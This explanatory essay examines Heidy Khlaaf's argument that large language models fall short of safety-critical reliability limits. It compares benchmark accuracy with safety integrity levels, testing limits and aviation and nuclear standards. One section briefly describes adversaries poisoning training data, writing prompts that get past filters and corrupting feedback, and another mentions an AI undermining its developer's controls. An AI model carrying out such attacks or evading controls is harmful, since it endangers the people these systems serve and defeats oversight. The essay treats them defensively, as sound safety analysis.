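# Heidy Khlaaf's argument that large language models cannot meet safety-critical reliability standards

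## What Khlaaf claims and where she claims it

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research institute. She argues that large language models (LLMs) make mistakes far too often for work in which a mistake can kill people. She has made this case most forcefully about military targeting and nuclear licensing. An LLM is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text; ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Several of her papers use the broader term "foundation model" for any general-purpose AI model that people adapt to many tasks, including models that handle images or sound, but her argument is mainly about LLMs.

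Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or badly damage property or the environment. Aircraft and nuclear plants are Khlaaf's usual examples. Builders of such systems must show beforehand that dangerous failures will stay rarer than an agreed limit. AI developers more often report accuracy, the share of test items a model gets right, which depends on which items the tester chose. Khlaaf compares accuracy figures with safety limits, and much depends on whether the two are comparable.

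Khlaaf objects to using large language models in safety-critical settings, not to AI in general. In a March 2026 PBS interview, *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare*, she described a botched email as a relatively harmless model error. She regretted that militaries were turning away from the task-specific models they had used for decades instead of improving them.

In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an August 2026 interview on Democracy Now!, Khlaaf said that she had worked in nuclear, defence and aviation before joining OpenAI. The host, Amy Goodman, said that Khlaaf had tried to help the company create its first safety frameworks. Trail of Bits, a software security company, published her report on AI risk assessment in 2023, and by October 2024 she was writing for AI Now. Her arguments reflect this background, in that she treats an LLM as a component that someone proposes to install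 and asks for the evidence that any other component would need.

### The argument in steps

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Every safety-critical use has a maximum tolerable failure rate.
2. LLMs err far more often than that.
3. The errors come from the way the models work, so they will persist.
4. Human review and guardrails (filters and extra training meant to block bad output) do not remove them.
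5. LLMs are therefore unfit for safety-critical uses.

Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra combine these arguments in the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which examines proposals to have generative AI draft licensing documents for nuclear plants. For instance, Lloyd's Register is working with Microsoft to use OpenAI's models for maritime nuclear projects, and Westinghouse has trained a model on its own nuclear data. Guerra and Khlaaf cite an OpenAI test of short factual questions on which GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%, and they say such scores fall far short of the 95–99% reliability that people expect of nuclear systems. They add that OpenAI has conceded that nobody can eliminate hallucinations (false or invented output that a model presents as fact). They argue that human review will not solve the problem, because people tend to trust a machine's recommendation without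 checking it (automation bias), and that guardrails will not solve it either, because attackers can get round them.

That last step is weaker than it looks. The research behind it concerns people who set out to break a model, and a filter that a determined attacker can defeat might still catch a good share of ordinary mistakes. Guerra and Khlaaf give no figure for that share. On ordinary mistakes they lean instead on two NASA researchers, Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who found no substantiated evidence that LLMs can write sound arguments for a safety case, and who doubted that further training on suitable text would fix this. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.)

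An error in a licensing file also would not necessarily cause an accident at a plant. Guerra and Khlaaf respond that working through the file is how the people responsible for a reactor come to understand and control its risks. On this view, even an error-free draft would do harm if it left the operator's engineers understanding less.

### From hazard analysis to the kill chain

The argument took about three years to reach that form. In 2022 Khlaaf wrote *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* with Pamela Mishkin, Joshua Achiam, Gretchen Krueger and Miles Brundage of OpenAI. It applied hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system can cause harm, to models that write computer code. Her Trail of Bits report, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, followed in March 2023. She later cited the report for the point that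 safety depends on context, so nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe in general. Two years after its publication, she also listed both works among the efforts that had left a gap because they applied safety methods to AI without settling how safe is safe enough.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) does not fill that gap either, and was not meant to. Khlaaf wrote it with Sarah Myers West, a colleague at AI Now, and Meredith Whittaker of Signal, the messaging service. *Mind the Gap* argues that policymakers' preoccupation with the chance that AI might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had drawn attention away from uses already under way, namely intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance.

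Khlaaf and her co-authors begin with training data. Commercial foundation models absorb personal information that developers scrape from the web or buy from data brokers, and the same information that helps target advertisements can help locate people. Attackers can recover some of this information from a model's answers without access to its weights (the numbers that training produces). Attempts to make a model "unlearn" someone's record can even expose that record. Limits on computing power or on the release of weights therefore miss one way military capability spreads. As precedent, they cite Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which the Israeli military used in its targeting in Gaza, though they acknowledge that none of these is a foundation model.

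The rest of the paper is about the new ways adversaries can attack a military system built on a commercial model. They can plant poisoned pages where training data will pick them up, write prompts that get past the filters, or corrupt the human feedback that developers use to tune the model. Defence engineers normally guard against such attacks with traceability, a record of every artifact in a system's development. Developers of commercial models cannot supply this record when they do not know where all their data and labour came from. Khlaaf and her co-authors conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI, and personal data, from commercial foundation models.

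*Mind the Gap* says little about error rates. It mentions the models' "constitutive lack of accuracy" only to set it aside for the moment, and later says that building models exclusively for the military would not cure the inaccuracies of neural networks. It gives no failure rate and no limit to compare one with, so it is the wrong paper to cite for the claim that LLMs fail too often. The sentence that sounds most like the reliability argument, that "it may be impossible to guarantee the security of these systems" to the level military deployment needs, is about attackers.

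Khlaaf and West introduced the limit in April 2025, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They define a risk threshold as the level of risk above which someone must act and below which people may accept the risk, and they illustrate it with the safety integrity levels that engineers use to cap how often a safety function may fail. They say that nobody has yet agreed on the right risk tolerances for AI, but also that foundation models must comply with established thresholds like anything else. These claims can be reconciled if the threshold depends on the use, so that a model that helps to shut down a reactor must meet the reactor's limit. They are harder to reconcile for tasks such as drafting a licence application or translating an intercepted call, where it is far from obvious which established threshold applies.

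The AI Now Institute has since used the nuclear argument in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, which calls on the US federal government to impose that ban on the ground that even minute errors could compromise nuclear safety.

During 2026 Khlaaf made her case mostly in public and mostly about war. She was responding to the US military's use of LLMs in its war with Iran and to a dispute between Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. In the PBS interview she argued that if Anthropic thinks its models are too unreliable for weapons that fire without human approval, it should also think them too unreliable for systems that recommend targets to a human, because the human will usually accept the recommendation. That summer the AI Now Institute and Airwars, which tracks civilian harm in conflicts, released *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*,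 a visual project on the steps from gathering intelligence to striking a target. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that militaries now chain several unreliable algorithms together along those steps.

In the same interview, Khlaaf called AI "a very powerful technology" and accepted that it can carry out cyberattacks. Her complaint is about its reliability, especially in situations unlike its training, and a very capable model can still be unreliable.

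### "Safety revisionism"

Khlaaf also accuses AI companies of changing the meaning of "safety". She and West call this safety revisionism. In engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming people or its surroundings, whatever its designers intended. They argue that in AI the word has shifted towards alignment (steering a model towards human goals) and stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading. A company can then call a model safe without showing that it works reliably in any particular job.

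Khlaaf and West's most detailed example is the safety case. Engineers first set a threshold, through risk analysis and public decision, and then write a safety case to show that the system meets it. They read Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as using the safety case to help set the threshold, which leaves the developer both choosing the threshold and vouching that its product meets it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and a 2024 paper on safety cases for advanced AI by Joshua Clymer and colleagues all use safety claims such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe. Khlaaf and West object that nobody quantifies "catastrophe" or says precisely what it covers. They also fault the UK's AI Security Institute and a US Defense Department task force for relying on similar evaluations of general capabilities.

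The dispute over vocabulary is also about who decides how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West take their principle from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists should only measure the risk, and society should decide how much of it to bear. Khlaaf and West argue that when an AI company sets its own thresholds, it is deciding how many deaths are acceptable.

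They have a good case that the companies have changed the definitions, and the passages they quote from the companies support it. Their claim about purpose is weaker. They say that the new definitions serve to speed up military adoption, but they also allow that AI developers may be weakening the old principles "purposely or inadvertently". They don't reject the companies' methods outright, and grant that evaluations of capabilities can be useful when safety thinking informs them. One of the two works they cite for this is Khlaaf's 2022 paper with OpenAI staff.

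A defender of the frameworks could answer that they address a different danger. Nobody has a failure history for an AI that helps make a pathogen or undermines its developer's controls, so a numerical limit may not be possible yet, and a vague target may be better than none. Khlaaf would call those dangers speculative. According to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, she told WIRED in November 2026 that people should separate real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and she pointed to the existing field of risk assessment. But her reliability argument does not depend on this dispute, because how companies use the word "safety" does not change how many mistakes LLMs make.

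### "Do not" and "cannot"

Khlaaf states her position most compactly in a short comment on the negotiations that Anthropic and OpenAI held with the US Department of War. She writes that "current LLM safety is far from" the reliability that defence and safety-critical work has long required. This claim is about today's models, so a better model could make it false. She also makes a claim about the technology itself, calling hallucinations "an inherent property of these models".

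Most of her wording elsewhere supports the first. Khlaaf and West write of militaries deploying systems that perform far below accepted thresholds. In the AI Now Institute report, Guerra and Khlaaf adapted the *Mind the Gap* passage on attacks to cover nuclear plants. They wrote of the risks of current models "as they stand", whereas *Mind the Gap* had said that security might be impossible to guarantee. On Democracy Now!, Khlaaf blamed the people who build and deploy the systems, which seems to imply that those people could do better.

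Often she claims only that nobody has shown that LLMs meet the standard. In safety engineering, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to run a system, so a regulator would refuse one that has not been shown to meet the standard just as it would refuse one known to fall short.

The claim that large language models cannot meet safety-critical standards needs further support. One argument for it, made in both *Mind the Gap* and *Safety Co-Option*, is that neural networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution", meaning tasks unlike those in their training data. War keeps producing such tasks. In her comment on the negotiations, Khlaaf says only that the models are "unlikely" to solve them, which is easier to defend because it is hard to say what counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the web.

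The other argument, from hallucination, has a gap because safety standards allow some failures. The strictest band in Khlaaf and West's table still allows a failure rate of up to 0.01%, or one in every 10,000 occasions on which the safety function has to act. An error that nobody can eliminate may still become rare enough to meet that limit. To conclude that permanent errors make the models permanently unfit, Khlaaf would need to show that the error rate on a given task has a floor above the limit for that task. Guerra and Khlaaf cite the concession that hallucinations will never disappear, but they do not say how rare hallucinations could become.

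## How failure limits are set and demonstrated

How rare an error has to be depends first on how much harm people will put up with. Khlaaf and West trace the modern way of settling this to Chauncey Starr, who looked for limits on nuclear risk among the dangers people already lived with. He proposed an upper bound of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year in a population of a million, because people normally accept about that much risk in everyday life. His design target was 10⁻⁸, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. (The passage they quote from Starr converts this target to 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but it works out at 0.01.)

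Starr's figures count deaths, so engineers work backwards from the accident to set a failure limit for a valve or a computer program. Suppose the pressure in a vessel would reach bursting point once every ten years if nothing stopped it, and the regulator will tolerate one burst every 100,000 years. The relief system then has to make bursts 10,000 times rarer, so it may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. That 10,000 is the risk reduction factor, which is 1 divided by the probability of failure on demand.

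Safety integrity levels sort safety functions by this factor. The first four columns below come from Khlaaf and West. The last column, which their table omits, gives the separate limits for functions in frequent or continuous use. These limits come from IEC 61508, the main international standard for industrial safety functions.

| Level | Safety | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
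|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | >99.99% | 0.001%–0.01% | 100,000–10,000 | 10⁻⁹–10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 99.9%–99.99% | 0.01%–0.1% | 10,000–1,000 | 10⁻⁸–10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 99%–99.9% | 0.1%–1% | 1,000–100 | 10⁻⁷–10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 90%–99% | 1%–10% | 100–10 | 10⁻⁶–10⁻⁵ |

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the probability of failure on demand is the right measure for a system that sits idle until trouble starts, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. A failure rate over time suits a system that is always in control. IEC 61508 sets the boundary between the two measures at one demand a year. The two scales roughly agree at that point, because a year has 8,760 hours and so 10⁻⁸ per hour is about 10⁻⁴ per year.

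The scales give different results when a system is used more often. A model that gets one answer in 10,000 dangerously wrong is on the edge of SIL 4 if a plant consults it once a year. If it answers 1,000 queries an hour, it fails dangerously every ten hours on average, 10,000 times the rate SIL 1 allows. A percentage of correct answers therefore means little for safety unless it is also specified how often the model will have to answer.

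### Numbers for systems, rigour for software

The best-known limit comes from civil aviation. A catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all flight control, should occur less often than about once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

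The figure excludes software faults. Engineers calculate it for the aircraft's systems, largely from hardware failure rates. Instead of a probability of failure, software gets a level from A (a fault could contribute to a catastrophe) to E (no effect on safety). The standard DO-178C prescribes how rigorously developers must specify, review and test software at each level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a passage in which the standard declines to give guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

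Other fields also treat hardware and software differently. IEC 61508 requires engineers to calculate failure probabilities for hardware, but for software it mostly recommends development practices that get stricter with each SIL. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, sets no failure rate. Manufacturers must assume that the software will fail and follow a stricter development process the more seriously a failure could hurt someone.

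Nuclear protection systems have very demanding numerical targets. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British power station, had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. For the proposed UK EPR reactor, the limit was once in a billion, according to *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini's (2011) look back at their earlier paper. Both targets are much stricter than the top level of the SIL table. Littlewood and Strigini found the tightening discouraging because engineers had not become correspondingly better at checking whether a system meets such a target.

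The US military's MIL-STD-882E is the most important standard for Khlaaf's argument about targeting. Khlaaf and West describe it in a footnote as defining thresholds for acceptable risk, which is a fair description of how it treats hardware. It combines the severity of a mishap with its probability, and the result determines how senior an official must accept the risk. For software, the standard largely leaves out probability as too hard to estimate, and bases the required rigour of development on the severity of the mishap and how much control the software has. A weapons programme could therefore comply without stating a failure rate for its software.

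Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because a more sophisticated system may protect its crew better against the enemy even if it breaks down more often. Starr had earlier noted that military organisations give more weight to the total harm across a society than to the harm to any one person. Khlaaf's appeal to long-established defence thresholds therefore needs support from a specific system and standard.

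The simplest version of Khlaaf's comparison doesn't work, because a model's 95% test score and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour measure different things. The test score reflects wrong answers on a selected set of questions, while the limit applies to disasters per hour across a whole aircraft. If Khlaaf demanded a failure rate from a model, a defender of LLMs could fairly complain of a double standard, since no regulator demands one from an autopilot's software. Whether the complaint succeeds depends on what regulators require instead and whether an LLM's developers could supply it.

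### What testing can show

Regulators do without a measured failure rate because testing can't produce one. If a system fails with probability p per use, its chance of getting through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, testers need enough failure-free trials that a system with failure rate p would pass them all only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives about 3/p trials.

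For the loosest failure rate in each SIL band, that means about 30 failure-free demands for SIL 1, 300 for SIL 2, 3,000 for SIL 3 and 30,000 for SIL 4. For 10⁻⁹ per hour, it means three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p, which is about 47,000 demands at SIL 4.

At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) also found that testing would take too long to demonstrate very low failure rates, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers would wait ten billion hours on average to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

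They also checked whether finding and fixing bugs would be a shortcut. In one program from an earlier experiment, six fixes had cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that pace continued, the program would meet the limit after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that common faults show up early, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it brings less improvement. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running.

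Both papers were written decades before ChatGPT and are about ordinary software, not AI. If the impossibility of demonstrating a 10⁻⁹ failure rate by testing ruled out LLMs, it would also rule out every fly-by-wire airliner.

The looser end of SIL 4 requires 30,000 trials, which is a modest amount of testing for an LLM. Butler and Finelli also made an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. They estimated an expected test time of 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test, and more than a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second. An LLM might qualify for this exception if it gives advice only occasionally.

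It is hard to run trials that count as evidence of reliability. They have to resemble real demands because, as Littlewood and Strigini stress, a reliability figure from one environment can't be carried over to another. Someone also has to establish the right answer to every question, which for a legal or intelligence judgement could take far longer than running the model. And the model has to stay unchanged, since even an ordinary bug fix can introduce a new fault, and retraining a neural network can change its answer to any question. Khlaaf's point about unfamiliar tasks is strongest for war, because engineers can't describe in advance the conditions a system must respond to, as they probably can for a reactor shutdown.

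The reliability that testing can demonstrate varies from system to system. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini called the idea that the same limit applies to all systems absurd. They denied having set such a limit, though readers have often credited them with one, usually a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. When a requirement is stricter than anyone can demonstrate, they saw a choice between keeping the system out of service, deploying it with limited confidence, and openly relaxing the requirement. They regarded relaxing it as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which is close to what Khlaaf and West take from Starr.

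### What conventional software offers instead

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe how makers of flight software build up another kind of evidence. Engineers describe the environment the system will work in and what it must do there, such as hold an aircraft at a given altitude. They look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down without a command, and write safety requirements to prevent or limit them. After checking that the requirements cover the hazards, they specify how the system will work, build it, and verify that it matches the specification.

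According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because the verification step failed. They trace software-related accidents to the requirements, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not addressed the danger of a single faulty sensor. They give no tally of accidents to support this. If they are right, the process has worked very well at making software meet its specification and has failed only when the specification was wrong.

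LLMs break this chain in several places. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the problem from inside the aircraft industry in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Developers of conventional software can trace each piece of code to the requirement it serves. They can't do this with a neural network because its behaviour comes from training data and is encoded in millions of weights that no human can read. Testers of conventional code also measure how much of it their tests have exercised, to find untested branches. This measure is useless for a neural network because nearly every neuron takes part in every calculation, so a single test can score 100%.

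This is true of any neural network, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that general-purpose models have a further problem at the start of the process. The developer does not know where customers will use the model, so it cannot describe the environment or list the hazards. The company that builds the model into a product has to do this, and it knows even less about how the model works. It can only test the model from the outside, which Bloomfield and Rushby judge to give very low confidence.

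Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, adds another minimum condition, that the same input should always give the same output. This is probably the lesser obstacle, because much of the variation in a chatbot's answers comes from random sampling, which an operator can turn off. Consistent output makes a model easier to test, but it doesn't make the model safer if it repeats the same mistake every time.

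The evidence for conventional software also has weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has produced an ultra-reliable system on all ten projects that used it, someone with no other information should give it only an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of succeeding on the next. They were also unimpressed by DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. In 2011 they still found little hard evidence that the recommended practices work, and thought it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 could not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL proves. Conventional developers can explain why their software should work and point to a long record of similar software that did. LLM developers can offer much less of either, which answers the charge of a double standard better than any comparison of percentages.

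A safety case brings such evidence together. Bloomfield and Rushby want it to state both how safe the system is and how confident the assessors are in that judgement. Reviewers challenge the case with "defeaters", specific doubts that must be refuted or accepted as remaining risk. The method doesn't exclude systems that contain an LLM, but someone would have to find a substitute for the specification and the trace from requirements to code that a safety case normally includes.

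Khlaaf and West use aircraft type certification to illustrate why the case must be made for a stated use. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves one particular design against the airworthiness requirements that apply to it. There is no approval for a vehicle in general, and Khlaaf and West think it makes just as little sense to judge a model fit for command and control because it solves puzzles well. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, not software on its own. But if nobody can call an LLM safe in general, the same reasoning rules out calling it unfit in general, so Khlaaf's conclusion has to be argued separately for each use.

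### Standards for machine learning in 2026

Standards bodies are trying to fill that gap, most cautiously in industrial safety. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) reported that nobody he knew who was working on the next edition of IEC 61508 saw any way for a deep neural network to meet the standard's software requirements. This is one specialist's account of his colleagues' views, but it matters because they are writing the standard.

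He added that many of them were working on a separate document, ISO/IEC 22440, about using neural networks inside a protective shell of other components. It builds on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes methods and risks. The part of ISO/IEC 22440 that gives examples was still a committee draft in April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on it.

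ISO/PAS 8800, an ISO specification from 2024, covers the safety of AI in cars from development through use on the road. In March 2026, the American engineering society SAE International published *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles*, which contains no mandatory requirements.

Aviation has the most developed plans. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control, limited to models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards. In aircraft, the standard would apply only up to level C, which excludes any function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) is deferred to a second edition. Developers routinely use it on LLMs, so most LLMs would seem to fall outside the first edition at any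 level. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, although EUROCAE's *WG-114* page had listed the end of the year.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to the different areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present, with comments due by August. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The paper lists LLMs among the emerging technologies for discussion at an event that month, which suggests that there will not be an approved route for them soon.

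The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude and leaves the decision to the pilot. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, whose failure would have only minor effects, and the FAA agreed on what evidence it would accept. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no machine learning at levels A or B, and will revisit that limit as assurance methods improve.

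## What the accuracy figures measure and how large the gap is

Khlaaf relies on five accuracy figures to show that LLMs fall short of these limits. Two come from tests of LLMs and two from image recognition systems. She gives no source for the fifth.

| Figure | Where Khlaaf uses it | System | LLM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Guerra and Khlaaf | GPT-4o and Claude on short factual questions | Yes |
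| Drop of up to 38% | Guerra and Khlaaf | Several models on altered medical exam questions | Yes |
| As low as 30% | PBS | Maven, a US military targeting system | No |
| 25% instead of 90% | PBS | An Air Force targeting program | No |
| 30–60% | Democracy Now! | AI in warfare generally | Unclear |

### The two tests of LLMs

The first figure comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that each have one undisputed answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) made the set hard on purpose, as they explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Question writers saw how four OpenAI models answered each question and could keep it only if at least one model got it wrong. One question asks for the exact date on which a Carrie Underwood album went gold.

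A SimpleQA score is therefore a poor guide to how often a model gets ordinary questions wrong. Question selection doesn't explain the whole result, though, because Claude did no better than GPT-4o even though the questions weren't chosen to be hard for Claude.

The two models that scored "below 50%" also differed in how often they were wrong. GPT-4o answered almost every question, getting 38% right and 61% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 29% right, but it declined to answer 35% of the questions and so was wrong on 36%. If wrong answers cause the harm, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the safer model despite its lower score.

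An engineer using a model to draft a nuclear licence application would normally give it the plant's documents, whereas SimpleQA tests what a model has retained from training. But an application contains a great many facts, and Wei and colleagues left open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) put the same questions to 16 LLMs both on their own and as parts of longer requests. The answers often did not match. Accuracy also depended on where in the request a question came, and errors tended to come in runs.

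The change behind the medical result was larger than the "small wording tweaks" Guerra and Khlaaf describe. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", so a model had to rule out every other option instead of recognising a familiar one. The result supports Guerra and Khlaaf's point that high exam scores may reflect patterns in the training data, but it is weaker evidence that rewording alone lowers accuracy. The 38% figure is the drop in accuracy for the worst-affected model, not a failure rate, so comparing it with a safety limit requires knowing that model's original accuracy.

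### The military figures

Khlaaf credited the Maven figure to an investigation from about two years earlier. Her description matches a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven recognised tanks correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow. Those figures would also account for the 30–60% range she later gave on Democracy Now!

The Air Force figure comes from a 2021 report in Defense One, a news site that covers the US military. An Air Force general described an experimental program for spotting missiles that was trained on images taken from one angle. On images from a different sensor at another angle, it was right about 25% of the time. The 90% was the program's confidence in its own answers. Khlaaf described this slightly differently to PBS, saying that the Air Force "thought" the model was 90% accurate. The case illustrates her argument about unfamiliar data well, though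 she made clear that it involved a vision model from before militaries used LLMs.

Maven is more confusing because the name now covers both kinds of AI. Khlaaf said on Democracy Now! that the Department of War had confirmed using Claude through Maven to help make targeting decisions. But Maven's accuracy at recognising tanks in 2024 doesn't measure how well Claude summarises intelligence or ranks targets. Khlaaf connects the two by saying that a lot of research has found commercial general-purpose models to be much less accurate than purpose-built military ones. She didn't name any of that research in the PBS interview, and she gave no accuracy figure in either interview specifically for an LLM choosing targets.

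Her best example of an LLM failing at this work is a mistranslation. According to an Associated Press investigation that she described on Democracy Now!, a model used by the Israeli military translated an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list. Someone caught the mistake, but a language error like this could kill. A single case isn't enough to estimate how often such errors happen.

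Khlaaf also told PBS that these models' average accuracy is as low as 50%, which she called not far from flipping a coin. The comparison holds only if there are two equally likely answers. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 is a legitimate target, and half of the vehicles a model picks out are targets. The model is right 500 times as often as random selection would be, so the coin comparison understates its skill. It would still be unsafe, because half of the strikes based on its choices would hit the wrong vehicle.

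Accuracy can also flatter a system. In the same example, a program that never picked out any vehicle would be 99.9% accurate.

### Have newer models got worse?

Guerra and Khlaaf wrote in 2025 that newer models were less accurate and hallucinated more, citing three news stories from that year. One, from TechCrunch, was about OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On OpenAI's own test of questions about people, o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions, about twice the rate of the older o1. This was a setback, but it concerned particular models on one test.

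Other results from the period, however, suggest that models were improving. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) introduced a 1,000-question version of SimpleQA that corrected wrong labels and removed repetitive questions. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 on a measure that combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. GPT-4o had scored 38.4 on the same measure in the original test. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also now an old model.

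The most useful results from 2026 come from a test of things people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 such questions. They too selected for difficulty, keeping a starting question in May and June 2026 only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. By November, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

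That is hard to reconcile with a general decline, although the test doesn't mainly measure invented facts, and the five models used for selection included small, cheap ones. Nearly three quarters of the remaining wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters less for drafting documents than for reading satellite images.

Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency. The questions come in families of four, a starting question and three close variants, and a model passes a family only if it gets every variant right in all four runs. The top five models passed 86% of families on average. The best passed 92.4%, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The worst of the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues chart passed 18.6%, so a buyer who chooses a cheaper model may get far less reliability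 than the headline scores suggest.

The drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than it would be if errors were independent. A model must give 16 correct answers to pass a family, so with an independent 3% chance of error on each, it would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of families. The errors must therefore cluster on certain questions, which a model repeatedly gets wrong while answering the rest almost perfectly. How often such a model fails in use would depend heavily on how often it faces such questions.

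### The size of the gap

The table below divides three error rates by the highest failure rate that each safety integrity level allows.

| Error rate | SIL 1 (10%) | SIL 2 (1%) | SIL 3 (0.1%) | SIL 4 (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, the average Khlaaf gave PBS | 5 times too high | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 14%, top models on whole families | 1.4 times too high | 14 | 140 | 1,400 |
| 3%, top models on single answers | Within the limit | 3 | 30 | 300 |

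Depending on the row and column, an LLM is either thousands of times too unreliable or good enough. The 14% row is the strictest fair reading of the 2026 results, because it counts a single error in 16 answers as a failure. The 3% row is closer to a failure rate per demand. The error rate would have to halve about eight times to get from 3% to the SIL 4 limit.

All of these multiples treat every wrong answer as a dangerous failure, though wrong answers usually aren't dangerous. A protection system that shuts down a healthy reactor has made an expensive mistake, but not a dangerous one, and the limits in IEC 61508 apply to dangerous failures. The rate to compare with those limits is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that are dangerous. A model that is wrong 3% of the time would meet the SIL 4 limit if no more than one in 300 of its errors were dangerous. The gap is also smaller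 than the table implies if the test questions are harder than the job, as SimpleQA's obscure trivia may well be.

The gap is larger when the job is harder than the test, as the Air Force found when it changed the camera angle. It also grows over a long piece of work, because errors add up. If a document states 200 facts and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, there is an 18% chance that at least one is wrong. Khlaaf and West make a similar point about targeting, where each stage passes its errors on to the next. Five stages that are each 97% accurate give the right result only 86% of the time, unless a later stage corrects an earlier mistake.

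Khlaaf told PBS that the US military hopes to use Maven to select 1,000 targets an hour. If 3% of those were wrong, Maven would select 30 wrong targets every hour.

Neither test could show that a model meets the SIL 4 limit. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so a perfect model would be marked wrong about 3% of the time. Humanity's First Exam has too few questions. By the 3/p rule for failure-free trials, a perfect score on its 544 questions would show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.55%, which is within the SIL 2 range. Even that would apply only if the questions resembled the model's actual task.

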